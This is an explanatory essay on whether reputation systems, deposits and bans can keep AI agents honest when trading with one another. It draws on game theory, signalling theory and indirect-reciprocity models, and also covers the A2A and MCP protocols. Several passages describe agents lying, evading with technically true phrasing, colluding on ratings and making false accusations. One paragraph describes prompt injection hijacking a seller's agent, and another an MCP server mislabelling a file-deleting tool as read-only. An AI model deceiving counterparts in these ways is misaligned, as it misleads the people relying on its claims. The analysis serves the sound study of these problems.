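# Can reputation and sanctions keep communication honest among AI agents?

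## Honest messages, reputation and sanctions among AI agents

AI agents are programs, most now built on large language models, that carry out multi-step tasks for a person or a company. They search, buy, negotiate, write code and hand work to other programs. When two agents with different owners deal with each other, each relies on what the other tells it, and often neither can check immediately. People who trade with strangers have long had the same problem, and they respond by keeping records of how others behaved, penalising offenders and no longer dealing with them. Whether these practices can make honesty advantageous for AI agents is partly a question for economics and evolutionary biology, where most of the theory comes from.

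A small data sale shows why honesty is hard to enforce. A seller's agent offers a file of 200,000 labelled customer messages for $500. The buyer's agent asks whether the file is clean, meaning free of duplicates and wrong labels, and the seller's agent says it is. The buyer cannot inspect the whole file first, because a buyer that already has the data has little reason to pay for it. So the buyer's agent pays, and any problems are discovered weeks later, if at all, when a model trained on the file performs badly. Meanwhile, a third agent, working for another company that bought the same file, posts a one-star rating and reports that a tenth of the records are duplicates.

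Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) sketch a similar sale in *Virtual Agent Economies*. One robot's agent offers to pay another robot's agent for a job nearby, and a third agent, for a fee, gives the second a summary of what it knows about the area. The second agent can use the summary to judge whether the price is fair, but the summary is worth the fee only if it is true.

### Claims, reports and ways of being wrong

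The seller's statement is a first-hand claim, meaning a message about the world, the sender's goods or the sender's own intentions, such as a promise to deliver by Friday. The rating is a report, meaning a message about another agent's conduct, as are gossip and accusations. Buyers can test the seller's claim by using the file, but the rating is harder to test because most of its readers have never had the file and are still deciding whether to buy it.

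A false claim can be a lie or an honest mistake. If the seller's agent ran a check, logged 20,000 duplicates and then called the file clean, it lied, because it made a statement that it internally represented as false so that the receiver would believe it. If its checking tool missed the duplicates because they differed by a stray space, it made an honest mistake. The buyer receives the same bad file either way, and the seller holds the log that would show which happened. An agent can also mislead through evasion, using silence, vagueness or pretended ignorance without making an explicit false claim about the matter. "The file passed our standard checks" is an evasion if the seller's agent knows that the standard checks never look for duplicates. A market that penalises only false statements gives its sellers a reason to learn evasion.

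Lies and mistakes affect reputation systems differently. In *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) reviewed simulations of gossip with conflicting results and traced the conflict to how each simulation represented falsehood. Reputation systems can withstand a fixed rate of error, but strategic lying can make them fail. This is roughly what one would expect, because random errors affect everybody and tend to average out over many ratings, whereas a liar chooses when to lie and whom to harm.

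Honesty also differs from cooperation, and much of the literature measures only cooperation, which means giving something up to benefit someone else. A seller's agent can be honest without cooperating, for example by admitting to the duplicates but refusing to remove them. A rater who gives a struggling partner an undeserved five stars is lying to help, and Giardini and colleagues note that people lie from generous motives as well as selfish ones. An experiment in which reputation makes people give more to each other therefore does not show that it makes them tell the truth. In almost all the models and experiments that Giardini and colleagues surveyed, gossip was assumed to be honest.

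### Why the buyer should not simply believe "clean"

The seller's answer is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Suppose that half of all such files are clean, and that a clean file is worth $800 to the buyer and a dirty one nothing. If buyers believed the word "clean", every seller would use it, because it would bring in the $500 price whether or not the file was clean. The word would then carry no information, and a sensible buyer's agent would fall back on what it knew beforehand. An even chance of $800 is worth $400 on average, which is less than the price, so the agent would decline. An honest seller cannot say anything that a dishonest one could not also say, so the clean file goes unsold along with the dirty one, although both parties to that sale would have gained.

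Cheap talk works well enough where interests agree. If the buyer's agent asks which format the file comes in, the seller gains nothing from a wrong answer, so the buyer can take the reply at face value. Where interests conflict, lying has to leave the sender worse off than telling the truth. According to Giardini and colleagues' summary of signalling theory, honest signals last where a cheat loses more by sending the signal than an honest sender does, or gains less. A money-back guarantee meets this condition because the seller of a dirty file will have to pay refunds more often. Reputation and sanctions try to create the same difference afterwards, by attaching a later loss to a false message that was free to send.

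### How the remedies are meant to work

A reputation is a record or score of past conduct that others use to decide how to treat an agent. It gives a seller a reason to be honest because lying can reduce future sales. Let *g* be the gain from one lie, *v* the value to the seller of being believed in each round, *w* the weight the seller puts on the next round relative to the current one, and *d* the chance that the lie is detected. A lie brings in *g* now but puts *v* at risk in later rounds. If *d* or *w* is close to zero, the record does not deter lying.

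Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as a kind of capital that earns income by attracting business. Its owner can preserve it or cash it in. They also separate the score from the amount of history behind it, so five stars from three buyers should draw less business than five stars from three thousand.

Reputation can work even between parties who will never meet again. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those who are known to have helped others and withhold help from those who are not. A helper gives up *c* so that another agent gains a benefit *b*, and expects the resulting good reputation to bring help from third parties later. The outcome depends heavily on the assessment rule, which turns an observed act into a good or bad reputation. In the simplest version, helping raises a publicly visible score and refusing lowers it, so an agent loses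 standing even for refusing to help a known cheat. More elaborate rules exist largely to fix this problem.

Third-party punishment is a penalty from someone the offence did not harm, who usually gives something up to impose it. The operator of the data market might hold a deposit from every seller and take part of it when a file turns out dirty. Unlike a bad rating, losing part of a deposit hurts even a seller that was planning to leave the market. But Gatta and colleagues point out that a deposit also ties up honest sellers' money and so makes honest trade less profitable.

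Ostracism goes further and excludes the offender from future interaction, temporarily or permanently. The operator can close the seller's account, or buyers' agents can each refuse its offers. Either way, the seller loses all its later *v* in that market unless it can return under another name.

These remedies share some failures. Second-order free riding means benefiting from enforcement while leaving the work to others. For example, the buyer's agent finds the duplicate records but posts nothing about them, because documenting them takes computing time and mostly benefits rival buyers. A false accusation is a mistaken or deliberately false report that an agent broke a rule, as when the buyer's own import script duplicates every tenth record and the buyer's agent blames the seller. (*f* denotes the chance that a check wrongly flags a true statement.) Collusion is an open or tacit agreement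 to coordinate praise, leniency or attacks regardless of the facts, as when two sellers of dirty files give each other five stars. Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. Paying agents for every accusation encourages more of them to speak up, but it also makes inventing offences profitable.

### What is different about AI agents

All of this would apply to human data brokers too, but software differs in what a record attaches to. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) compare human and machine identity in *AI Identity* and find that little in an agent stays fixed. An owner can copy the agent's model, rewrite its system prompt (the instructions that set its role), and replace or share its login credentials.

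Copying causes two problems for reputation systems. First, one identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous instances, all presenting the same credential, and if the system counts each instance as a separate participant, one party gets hundreds of votes. Second, one party can register many individually valid identities and present them as independent. These are Sybil identities, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swarms of them among the main threats to any scheme for holding agents accountable. In the data market, for example, the five-star raters may all be the seller. Copying can also help, because one copy's conduct is evidence about the others, while one broker's conduct is not evidence about another broker's. This evidence is weak, however, since the same model can give different outputs to the same input and behaves differently under different instructions.

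Re-prompting makes an agent's record a weaker guide to its future conduct. A seller can earn a year of good ratings with a careful agent and then change its instructions, or swap in another model under the same name. Outsiders can also change the agent's behavior without the owner's consent through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and takes for instructions. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout. If a rival hijacks the seller's agent this way and makes it call a dirty file clean, the claim is false, but it is much less clear whether the seller deserves the bad rating.

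A bad reputation is a weaker penalty when an agent can re-register under a new name. Conventional platforms make identities hard to replace by verifying payment details or business papers and keeping transaction histories. Gatta and colleagues argue that where anyone can register an agent, its owner may find it easier to abandon a ruined name and start again than to protect a good one.

An AI agent has no legal standing and owns nothing itself, but a fine or ban can still deter dishonesty through its owner, who may change the agent's instructions to protect future income. The sanction can also deter the agent directly, if the agent behaves differently after reading that its record will suffer. Language models may well respond to such warnings, but the response has to be measured and could vary a good deal between models.

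### Protocols that carry the messages

The standards that agents use to communicate don't settle most of this. The two best known are the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) says that A2A defines how agents communicate and coordinate across organisations, and that MCP defines how agents connect to tools and data sources. In the example, the buyer's agent would typically contact the seller's agent over A2A, and the seller's agent might fetch the file from its own database over MCP.

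Google released A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The protocol standardises an Agent Card (a file stating who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it), the task, the messages about the task, and the artifact the task produces (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The other agent is opaque by design, so the buyer's agent sees the card and the task's stages but not the seller's model, memory, tools or plan. The seller's agent could therefore deliver the dirty file as its artifact and mark the task as completed while following the format perfectly.

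Agent Cards are self-declared, so a dishonest operator can publish a false one. Version 1.0 of A2A allows signed cards, which tie the contents to the publisher's cryptographic key and reveal tampering. A signature helps a reputation system by establishing who made a claim, but it does not make the claim true. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that neither A2A nor MCP lets an agent prove that it has the capabilities it declares.

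MCP's designers faced the cheap-talk problem when they let a server, the program that offers tools to an agent, label a tool "read-only" so that the agent can use it without asking a person first. During the design review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what use the label would be to a client that could not trust it. The designers compromised by treating every label as a hint and letting each client decide how far to believe it. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), warns that "an untrusted server can lie", for instance by calling a tool read-only and then deleting the user's files. In practice, most clients trust any server that a user has installed.

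In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five agent protocols and found that only one, ERC-8004, was built around deciding whom to trust. ERC-8004 is a draft Ethereum standard with public registries for identity, feedback and validation. Kang and Diponegoro also note that Amazon's commercial registry of agents includes no trust scores or behavioural reputation. Web protocols never gave buyers assurance about online shops either. That assurance came from ratings, refunds and courts, and most of the equivalent for agents has yet to be built.

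### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model shows what is possible under stated assumptions. It might prove that the data seller stays honest whenever *d* exceeds some threshold, but it cannot establish what *d* is in any actual market. The assumptions can also be generous. Giardini and colleagues point out that the standard models of indirect reciprocity assume every agent has unlimited memory and access to a public, accurate record, which is close to assuming that the rater in the example is truthful and that everyone has read the rating.

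Laboratory experiments show what people did in one setting. The experimenter can plant the dirty file, and so know for certain who lied, and can run the same market with and without ratings to see whether the ratings made the difference. But the stakes are usually small and the market lasts only an hour or so. Many experiments on gossip also gave participants no reason to lie, so they provide little evidence on whether reputation restrains lying. Simulations with language-model agents have the same strengths and are much cheaper to repeat, and researchers can use them to measure directly how often current models break their promises. However, the results are specific to a particular model and prompt, and may not hold for the next release.

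Data from deployed platforms show what happens at scale, when real money is involved and participants have strong incentives to game the system. However, these data lack controls, and usually nobody knows which of the files sold were dirty. If 98 per cent of the ratings in a data market are five stars, the sellers may be honest, disappointed buyers may be keeping quiet, or the raters may be the sellers' own agents, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

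## Models of a speaker whose statements are checked later

Suppose the data seller offers a new file every week and each time says whether the file is clean. Cleaning costs money, so in any week the seller can save money by skipping it and calling the file clean anyway. Buyers test some of the files afterwards, and once they catch a false claim, nobody in the market believes the seller again. Economists treat this as a repeated game, and the simplest version gives an exact limit on how much the seller can gain from a lie before lying becomes more profitable than honesty.

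### How large a gain the threat deters

An honest seller earns *v* in every round. The next round counts for *w* of the current one and the round after that for *w*², so all later rounds together are worth *wv* + *w*²*v* + *w*³*v* and so on, which sums to *wv*/(1 − *w*). A lie adds *g* now, and with probability *d* it costs the seller that whole sum. Honesty therefore pays as long as

*g* ≤ *w* · *d* · *v* / (1 − *w*).

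A seller that plans to lie every week until somebody catches it faces the same limit as one that plans to lie once.

Let *v* be 1, so that we measure gains in rounds of honest income, and let *w* be 0.9. All later income is then worth 9. If buyers detect one lie in five (*d* = 0.2), the threat of losing that income deters lies that gain up to 1.8. A seller that earns $100 a week will not lie to save $150 on cleaning, but it will lie to save $200. If buyers detect only one lie in twenty, the limit falls to 0.45, and the seller will lie to save $50.

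The weight *w* reflects both the seller's patience and the chance of another round. If an agent's project has an even chance of ending each week, *w* is at most 0.5, so the agent's later income is worth at most 1, and a detection rate of 0.2 deters only lies that gain it 0.2 or less.

Exclusion can also be temporary. A seller excluded for only the next five rounds gives up *w* + *w*² + … + *w*⁵, or about 3.69, and with *d* = 0.2 the limit falls from 1.8 to about 0.74. The five-round ban deters about two-fifths as much as a permanent one because the nearest rounds carry the most weight.

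### What wrongful flags do to the limit

Checks also go wrong. Suppose a check flags a true statement with probability *f*, and buyers exclude the seller anyway because they cannot tell the difference. Let *V* be the value of being an honest seller in good standing. Such a seller earns *v* now and keeps its standing with probability 1 − *f*, so *V* = *v* + *w*(1 − *f*)*V*, which gives *V* = *v*/(1 − *w*(1 − *f*)). A lie now raises the chance of exclusion from *f* to *d*, where before it raised it from zero. Honesty pays as long as

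*g* ≤ *w*(*d* − *f*)*V*.

False positives weaken deterrence as well as harming honest sellers. With *d* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05, the limit drops from 1.8 to about 0.93. The narrower gap between *d* and *f* would lower it to 1.35 on its own. The rest of the drop comes from *V*, which falls from 10 to about 6.9 because a seller that can expect to lose its place after 20 honest sales has less to lose by lying.

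A stricter check can deter less lying than a lax one. Suppose the market operator starts flagging anything suspicious, which doubles the detection rate to 0.4 but raises the rate of wrongful flags to 0.2. The limit then falls to 0.64.

| Chance of flagging a lie (*d*) | Chance of flagging a true claim (*f*) | Exclusion | Largest gain deterred | Value of staying honest (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
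| 0.2 | 0 | permanent | 1.80 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0 | permanent | 0.45 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | five rounds | 0.74 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | permanent | 0.93 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | five rounds | 0.47 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | permanent | 0.64 | 3.6 |

Longer bans always deter more in this model if *d* exceeds *f*, but they also harm honest sellers more whenever some flags are wrong. A permanent ban also removes a seller's reason to tell the truth, since nobody will ever believe that seller again. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) studies an outcome of this kind, in which a player with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps the bad reputation.

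### Why honest speakers need not pay

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that honesty depends on what a signaler loses by deviating from the honest signal, and that the honest signal itself can require no sacrifice. Biologists had long explained honest signals by the burden of producing them. On that account, a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because a weak bird could not sustain one, and agents with conflicting interests could not rely on messages that take little effort to send.

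In the simplest model by Lachmann and colleagues, honesty follows almost by definition. A signaller of quality *q* loses nothing by claiming any quality up to *q*, but claiming more is fatal. Everyone wants to look as good as possible, so each signaller claims exactly its own *q* and loses nothing. Lachmann and colleagues then proved that the penalty can be less drastic. The loss can be a smooth function of the claimed quality, and arbitrarily small for honest signals, if it rises steeply enough just above the truth.

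Such a cost function can arise when receivers punish false signals. A male sparrow's black bib advertises fighting ability and takes almost no energy to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. A rival can test the claim by starting a fight. A peahen cannot test a male's genetic quality before she mates, so the tail itself has to burden the male for the signal to stay honest. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict signals that are easy to produce where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim, and burdensome signals elsewhere. The data buyer can verify the claim, but only after some weeks.

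The deterrence condition gives the same result. If *f* is zero and *g* is below the limit, nobody lies, buyers never exclude anyone, and the honest seller keeps its full 10. At *f* = 0.05, the honest seller loses about 3.1 in expected income. Lachmann and colleagues likewise found that honest senders incur losses when receivers sometimes misread their signals and punish them. They conclude that punishment by receivers favours precise language, because misunderstandings can then lead to large losses.

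They also observe that people punish some falsehoods and ignore others. If a car does 20 miles to the gallon and the dealer says 30, the buyer may sue or tell everyone. If the dealer says 10, the buyer will probably do nothing, although the statement is just as false. People resent misleading claims that hurt them. Buyers who punish on that basis can also punish evasion, such as the seller's "passed our standard checks".

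Lachmann and colleagues expect easily produced signals to be unreliable in one-off dealings, when nobody can verify the claim, and when the gain from deception exceeds the expected punishment. They also leave open why anyone would take the trouble to punish. Even if an honest equilibrium exists (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone), a population may not reach it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, which develops the same line of argument, warns that senders and receivers may settle on a partly or wholly dishonest equilibrium.

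### Credibility that is built and then spent

When a claim is a matter of degree, a conflict of interest can make a message less precise without making it worthless. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

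For example, an agent might advise a client on how many hours of cleaning a file needs, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The agent's owner sells the cleaning and wants the client to buy ten hours more than necessary. For the owner, overshooting that target is as bad as undershooting it by the same amount. If the client believed exact figures, the agent would add ten to each, so the client cannot believe them. But the agent can credibly say "under 30" or "over 30", and the client responds by buying 15 hours or 65, the middle of each range. When the true need is exactly 30, the owner wants to sell 40 hours, which is 25 away from both, so the two messages serve the owner equally well. Below 30 the agent prefers the lower message, and above 30 the higher one. If the owner wanted only five extra hours, the agent could credibly distinguish up to three ranges. If the owner wanted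 25 or more, no message would carry any information.

Later checks can make more precise messages believable, but they also give a dishonest adviser a reason to tell the truth for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and under some conditions then benefits from using that credibility to deceive the listener.

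A clean record can't distinguish a seller that is honest by nature from an opportunist that is waiting for a large contract, because both will describe every $500 file accurately. If a buyer starts out thinking the two types equally likely, its confidence that the seller is honest stays at 50 per cent after five accurate claims, or even fifty. If opportunists instead told the truth only half the time, five accurate claims in a row would raise that confidence to about 97 per cent.

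The deterrence condition shows when such a seller will use its good record to profit from a lie. With *w* = 0.9 and *v* = 1, a detection rate of 0.2 is enough to deter the seller from saving the usual 1 on cleaning. Deterring a lie that would bring in 5 on a single contract takes a detection rate of at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Buyers should therefore check the largest deals most often, although a long good record makes it natural to check them least.

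*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose private information is sometimes wrong. Because the public cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose an honest forecaster is right three times in four, while an opportunist reverses its forecast half the time and so is right half the time. A listener starts at even odds that the forecaster is honest. One wrong forecast lowers the listener's estimate to one in three, and two right forecasts after that bring it back above one half. If the forecaster's information were perfect, the first wrong forecast would have shown that the forecaster was an opportunist.

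An honest forecast is wrong a quarter of the time and a reversed one three-quarters of the time, so *f* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.75. Even when the listener checks every forecast and excludes each forecaster after its first error, the largest gain that exclusion deters is only about 1.4, compared with 9 if the information were perfect.

A seller might also want to mix truth and falsehood in fixed proportions. In the original data sale, half the files are clean, a clean file is worth $800 and the price is $500, so the buyer breaks even if "clean" is true 62.5 per cent of the time. If the seller could bind itself to call every clean file clean, along with exactly 60 per cent of the dirty ones, the buyer would break even and the seller would sell 80 per cent of its files instead of 50. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, asked whether concern for future credibility can replace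 that commitment when receivers get a noisy check after each round. They found that it can do so fully only if the sender's best commitment is an honest one, so reputation supports truthfulness better than it supports a fixed mix of truth and falsehood.

### When honest speakers distort

In Sobel's model and in Benabou and Laroque's, the good adviser tells the truth by assumption. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, let the good adviser choose what to report, and found that concern for its reputation can make it lie. His adviser receives an imperfect signal about which of two states holds and reports it to a decision maker. A good adviser wants the same decision as the decision maker, while a bad one always pushes the decision in the same direction. The decision maker later learns the true state and revises its opinion of the adviser.

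In the data market, this adviser could be a reviewing agent that is right about files three times in four. The buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the reviewer is bad, meaning that it secretly works for the seller and calls every file clean. We assume for now that a good reviewer always reports what it finds. If the reviewer says "clean" and the file turns out dirty, the buyer's estimate that the reviewer is good falls from 50 to 20 per cent. If the file turns out clean, the estimate still falls, to 43 per cent, because a bad reviewer would certainly have said "clean" too. If the reviewer says "dirty", the estimate rises to 100 per cent whether or not the file is dirty.

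A good reviewer that has found a clean file therefore has to choose between helping the buyer today and protecting its reputation. It cares about its reputation for the buyer's sake, because it wants the buyer to listen to its good advice later. If later decisions matter enough, it will call the clean file dirty. But then the buyer learns less from "dirty", so a false "dirty" does less damage and the reviewer has even more reason to give one. Morris proved that when the later decisions are important enough relative to the current one, the adviser's message conveys no information in the current round.

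The effect depends on how the bad adviser is biased. In Sobel's model, the bad adviser wants the opposite of whatever the listener should do, so neither message is suspicious in itself. Morris assumes that the bad adviser always favors the same answer, which fits a market better because sellers nearly always want the answer "clean". In his model, records can still restrain bad advisers and help expose them, but the decision maker may end up better or worse off overall.

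Truth-telling becomes possible again if the adviser has perfect information and cares enough about later decisions, or if it can prove afterwards what signal it received. Software agents may be able to prove this more easily than human experts, whose judgement is often tacit. A tamper-proof log of the reviewer's tests would let the buyer judge the report against what the reviewer saw, so an honest "clean" report would no longer look like a favour to the seller.

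Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, use a car mechanic to show an extreme case of the problem. A bad mechanic replaces the engine whatever is wrong with the car, so a good mechanic who replaces an engine looks bad. To protect their reputation, the good mechanic may recommend a tune-up for a car that needs a new engine. Motorists foresee this and stay away, so nobody gains from having an honest mechanic. They also show that such losses are avoidable when all the parties have long-run objectives, as when the same motorist keeps coming back.

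According to *When is Reputation Bad?*, this happens because customers are free to stay away and everything the expert could do to attract them might also be a sign of a bad expert. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that limiting the record to recent periods does not help much in the mechanic's market. With a long window, one bad sign keeps motorists away, and their absence then puts off later motorists. With a short window, motorists never learn enough to change their decisions. No window length in between lets them learn something useful without tempting the mechanic to distort.

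### A reputation for keeping one's word

A record could instead show only whether a speaker did what it said it would. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a firm that deals with a series of one-time customers and tells each one what it is about to do. Each customer sees the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past. An honest firm chooses freely what to announce but always does it, while an opportunistic firm can do something else.

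Such a record lets a firm vary its quality with its costs. In their example, high quality is worth providing when costs are low, and the firm then earns 1 from a trusting customer. When costs are high, the firm does best to admit to low quality and earn 0. If costs are low 80 per cent of the time, a firm that always says which case it is in, and is believed, averages 0.8. A firm with a reputation for always providing high quality must also provide it when costs are high, losing 1 each time, so it averages only 0.6.

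Yet the firm may never get this benefit. If customers take any promise of high quality as a sign of an opportunist, even an honest firm is better off announcing and providing low quality, and customers stay away. Nobody ever sees a promise of high quality kept, so nothing corrects the customers' belief, and the firm earns 0 however patient it is. As with Morris's reviewer, listeners treat a statement that may be true as a sign of a bad type.

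A little uncertainty about what the firm is able to do solves this problem. Suppose that in 1 per cent of periods the firm can provide only high quality, perhaps because an inspector is present, and in another 1 per cent only low quality. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality, so the promise no longer proves that the firm is dishonest. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient firm then earns close to its ideal payoff in every equilibrium. In the example, the firm is guaranteed about 0.78, close to the ideal 0.8.

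The proof works because customers cannot go on doubting a firm that keeps its promises. In the example, a customer buys if the firm is more likely than not to keep a promise of high quality. Suppose customers are initially 10 per cent sure that the firm is honest, and ignore what the promise itself reveals. Each time the firm keeps a promise that they thought would probably be broken, their confidence in its honesty at least doubles, reaching at least 20, then 40, then 80 per cent. The firm therefore loses at most three sales to distrust, which matters little to a patient firm but a great deal to one that expects to make only four sales.

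Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to sellers that describe the quality of a finished product, as the data seller does. The guarantee holds if quality depends partly on luck, so that any level of effort can produce any quality. It fails if effort alone determines quality, and the seller can then be stuck at zero even when buyers can see every past description and product. Data cleaning is probably closer to the first case, because a careful seller sometimes misses duplicates and a careless one sometimes starts with a file that has none.

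## Models of reputation passed on by third parties

A buyer that has never dealt with a seller relies on what other agents report. Biologists and economists study this situation with models of indirect reciprocity, most of which assume the reports are true. In the few where reporters can lie, cooperation tends to collapse unless the reporters also have reputations to lose.

The basic set-up is the donation game, in which two agents meet and each decides whether to pay *c* so that the other gains a larger amount, *b*. In each decision, the agent choosing whether to pay is the donor and the other is the recipient. Suppose two data sellers' agents can check each other's files before a sale, and each check costs $1 in computing time and saves the other seller $3. If both agents check, each ends up $2 better off, but an agent always saves $1 by refusing, whatever the other does. The two will probably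 never meet again, so the only reason to help is what later partners will hear about it.

### Who deserves a bad name

The table shows how four assessment rules judge a donor. *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022) compares the first three. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* compares language models' judgements with those of standard rules, including the fourth, shunning.

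| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Image scoring lowers a donor's score for any refusal to help, even when the recipient is a known cheat. A donor that cares about its own score should therefore help everyone, including cheats, even though refusing to help cheats makes cheating unprofitable.

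Mistakes also spread under image scoring. Suppose all agents help good partners and refuse bad ones, and agent A once fails to help because of a software fault. A's next partner, B, refuses A and so gets a bad reputation, while A helps B and recovers its good one. B's next partner then refuses B and gets a bad reputation too. From then on, some agent always has a bad reputation because of that one software fault, and each new fault starts another chain. Under standing or stern judging, B keeps its good reputation and the chain ends.

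*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes how Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for rules under which cooperation survives such errors. Their rules could also depend on the donor's own earlier reputation, which gives eight situations to judge and 256 ways of judging them. With 16 ways of acting on those reputations, there were 4,096 combinations. Only eight, now known as the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and stable.

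The leading eight rules share three judgements. Helping a good recipient earns a donor a good name, even if it had a bad one, so offenders can recover. Refusing a good recipient earns a donor a bad name. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good; image scoring and shunning lack this third judgement. The eight rules differ only in how they judge a good donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that helps or refuses a bad recipient. Standing and stern judging are among the eight. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) has since identified every stable rule for the case where reputations are public, including the leading eight.

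People seem to judge in a similar way. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* reports an experiment in which reputations could be good, neutral or bad. Helping raised a donor's reputation by one level. Refusing to help generally lowered it by one level, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged.

### When observers disagree

To apply any of the leading eight, an observer has to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model in effect has a central authority that sees all behaviour and assigns reputations, as *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out. Everybody therefore agrees on who is good.

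In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave each agent its own private list of good and bad agents, and let agents miss or misread some of what happened. Suppose that A misreads one act and becomes the only agent to think that B is bad. When A next meets B, it refuses to help. Everyone else sees A refuse to help a good agent and wrongly concludes that A is bad, although A was following the rule of refusing agents it considers bad.

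Stern judging is especially prone to this problem. An observer that uses it approves of a donor exactly when the donor treated the recipient as the observer would have. So if two observers disagree about the recipient, they also disagree about the donor. Disagreements therefore never disappear, and each misreading adds to them. If each observer misreads one act in twenty, two observers that start in full agreement will agree about roughly 90 per cent of agents after judging everyone once, 83 per cent after judging them twice and 56 per cent after ten times, when tossing coins would give 50 per cent. Under the standing rule, observers that disagree about the recipient still agree about any donor that helps, because the rule always counts helping as good, so some disagreements disappear.

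The simulations show the same breakdown. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) describes a population of 90 agents. A third followed one of the leading eight rules, a third always helped and a third never did. Agents saw 90 per cent of the interactions and misread 5 per cent. After two million interactions, agents that used stern judging had effectively random opinions of everyone, and agents that used a related rule, judging, considered everyone bad. Agents that used any of the other six rules could still tell those that never helped from those that followed the same rule.

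Hilbe and colleagues also let agents copy whichever strategy earned more, in a population of 50 where help gave the recipient five times what the donor lost. Agents that never helped came to dominate against four of the eight rules, and cooperation disappeared under one other. Two rules survived at moderate frequencies, and only one, a variant called consistent standing, took over the population. Even where a rule persisted, the cooperation rate typically stayed below 70 per cent.

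Forgiving some apparent offences at random limits the harm from misread acts when two agents meet repeatedly, but Schmid found that it fails for the leading eight norms. Finer scores work much better. If agents score each other on a scale with several steps and count anyone above a threshold as good, a single misread act rarely gives a good agent a bad reputation. Schmid found that cooperation then stays high even when misreadings become more frequent.

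Agents can also reduce disagreement by sharing their opinions. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, simulated learning agents that formed opinions from what they saw and then averaged them with the opinions of agents within a set distance. This distance ranged from no sharing to sharing with everyone, and it affected how much the agents cooperated in both a group version of the prisoner's dilemma and a game where they harvested apples from a supply they could exhaust. But Wu's agents always share their real opinions. Wu also observes that sharing opinions can lead a population to agree on an inaccurate assessment.

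Gossip can mislead even if every message is accurate. Majewski and Giardini (2025), in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, placed 16 to 36 agents on networks of real friendships and antipathies. Agents never altered the content of gossip, but each decided whether to pass it on based on its relationships with the listener and the target and on whether the news was good or bad. The population as a whole became richer under this gossip, but cooperators suffered because they could not tell which agents were defectors. In a market of AI agents, reviewers who never make a false report could cause similar harm by staying silent about their business partners.

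### When reporters can lie

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) adds lying to an existing model with private opinions. Between rounds of the game, agents ask each other about third parties and adopt the answers they get. In the original model, reporters make only random mistakes, and enough conversation removes them. In the new version, an agent can tell the truth, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or always report the opposite of what it believes.

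Each simulated population had 100 agents. At the start, 80 per cent reported honestly, 80 per cent followed the cooperative strategy for the assessment rule in force, and the rest had strategies drawn at random. More successful strategies then spread. Under standing and stern judging, the cooperative strategy was to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Under image scoring and shunning, agents punished bad recipients instead of refusing them, losing 1 to take 4 from the recipient. Each rule had 1,700 runs, with *c* fixed at 1 and *b* set to one of 17 values between 1 and 5.

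Cooperation nearly always collapsed. After 10,000 generations it had survived in under 3 per cent of all runs: 96 with standing, 89 with shunning, 2 with image scoring and none with stern judging. Starting with 90 per cent honest reporters and 90 per cent cooperators made little difference. Cooperation then survived in 107 runs with standing, 105 with shunning and as few as before with the other two rules. Számadó and colleagues attribute the better results to how standing and shunning treat a donor that meets a bad recipient, since under each rule the donor is judged the same way whatever it does.

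The liars in this model won without gaining anything from their lies. A report does not affect the reporter's own income, so selection neither favours honest reporters nor removes liars, and the share of liars drifts at random. Honest agents also pass on lies they have heard and believed. Agents that reverse every report keep both opinions about a target in circulation, so further conversation no longer brings agreement.

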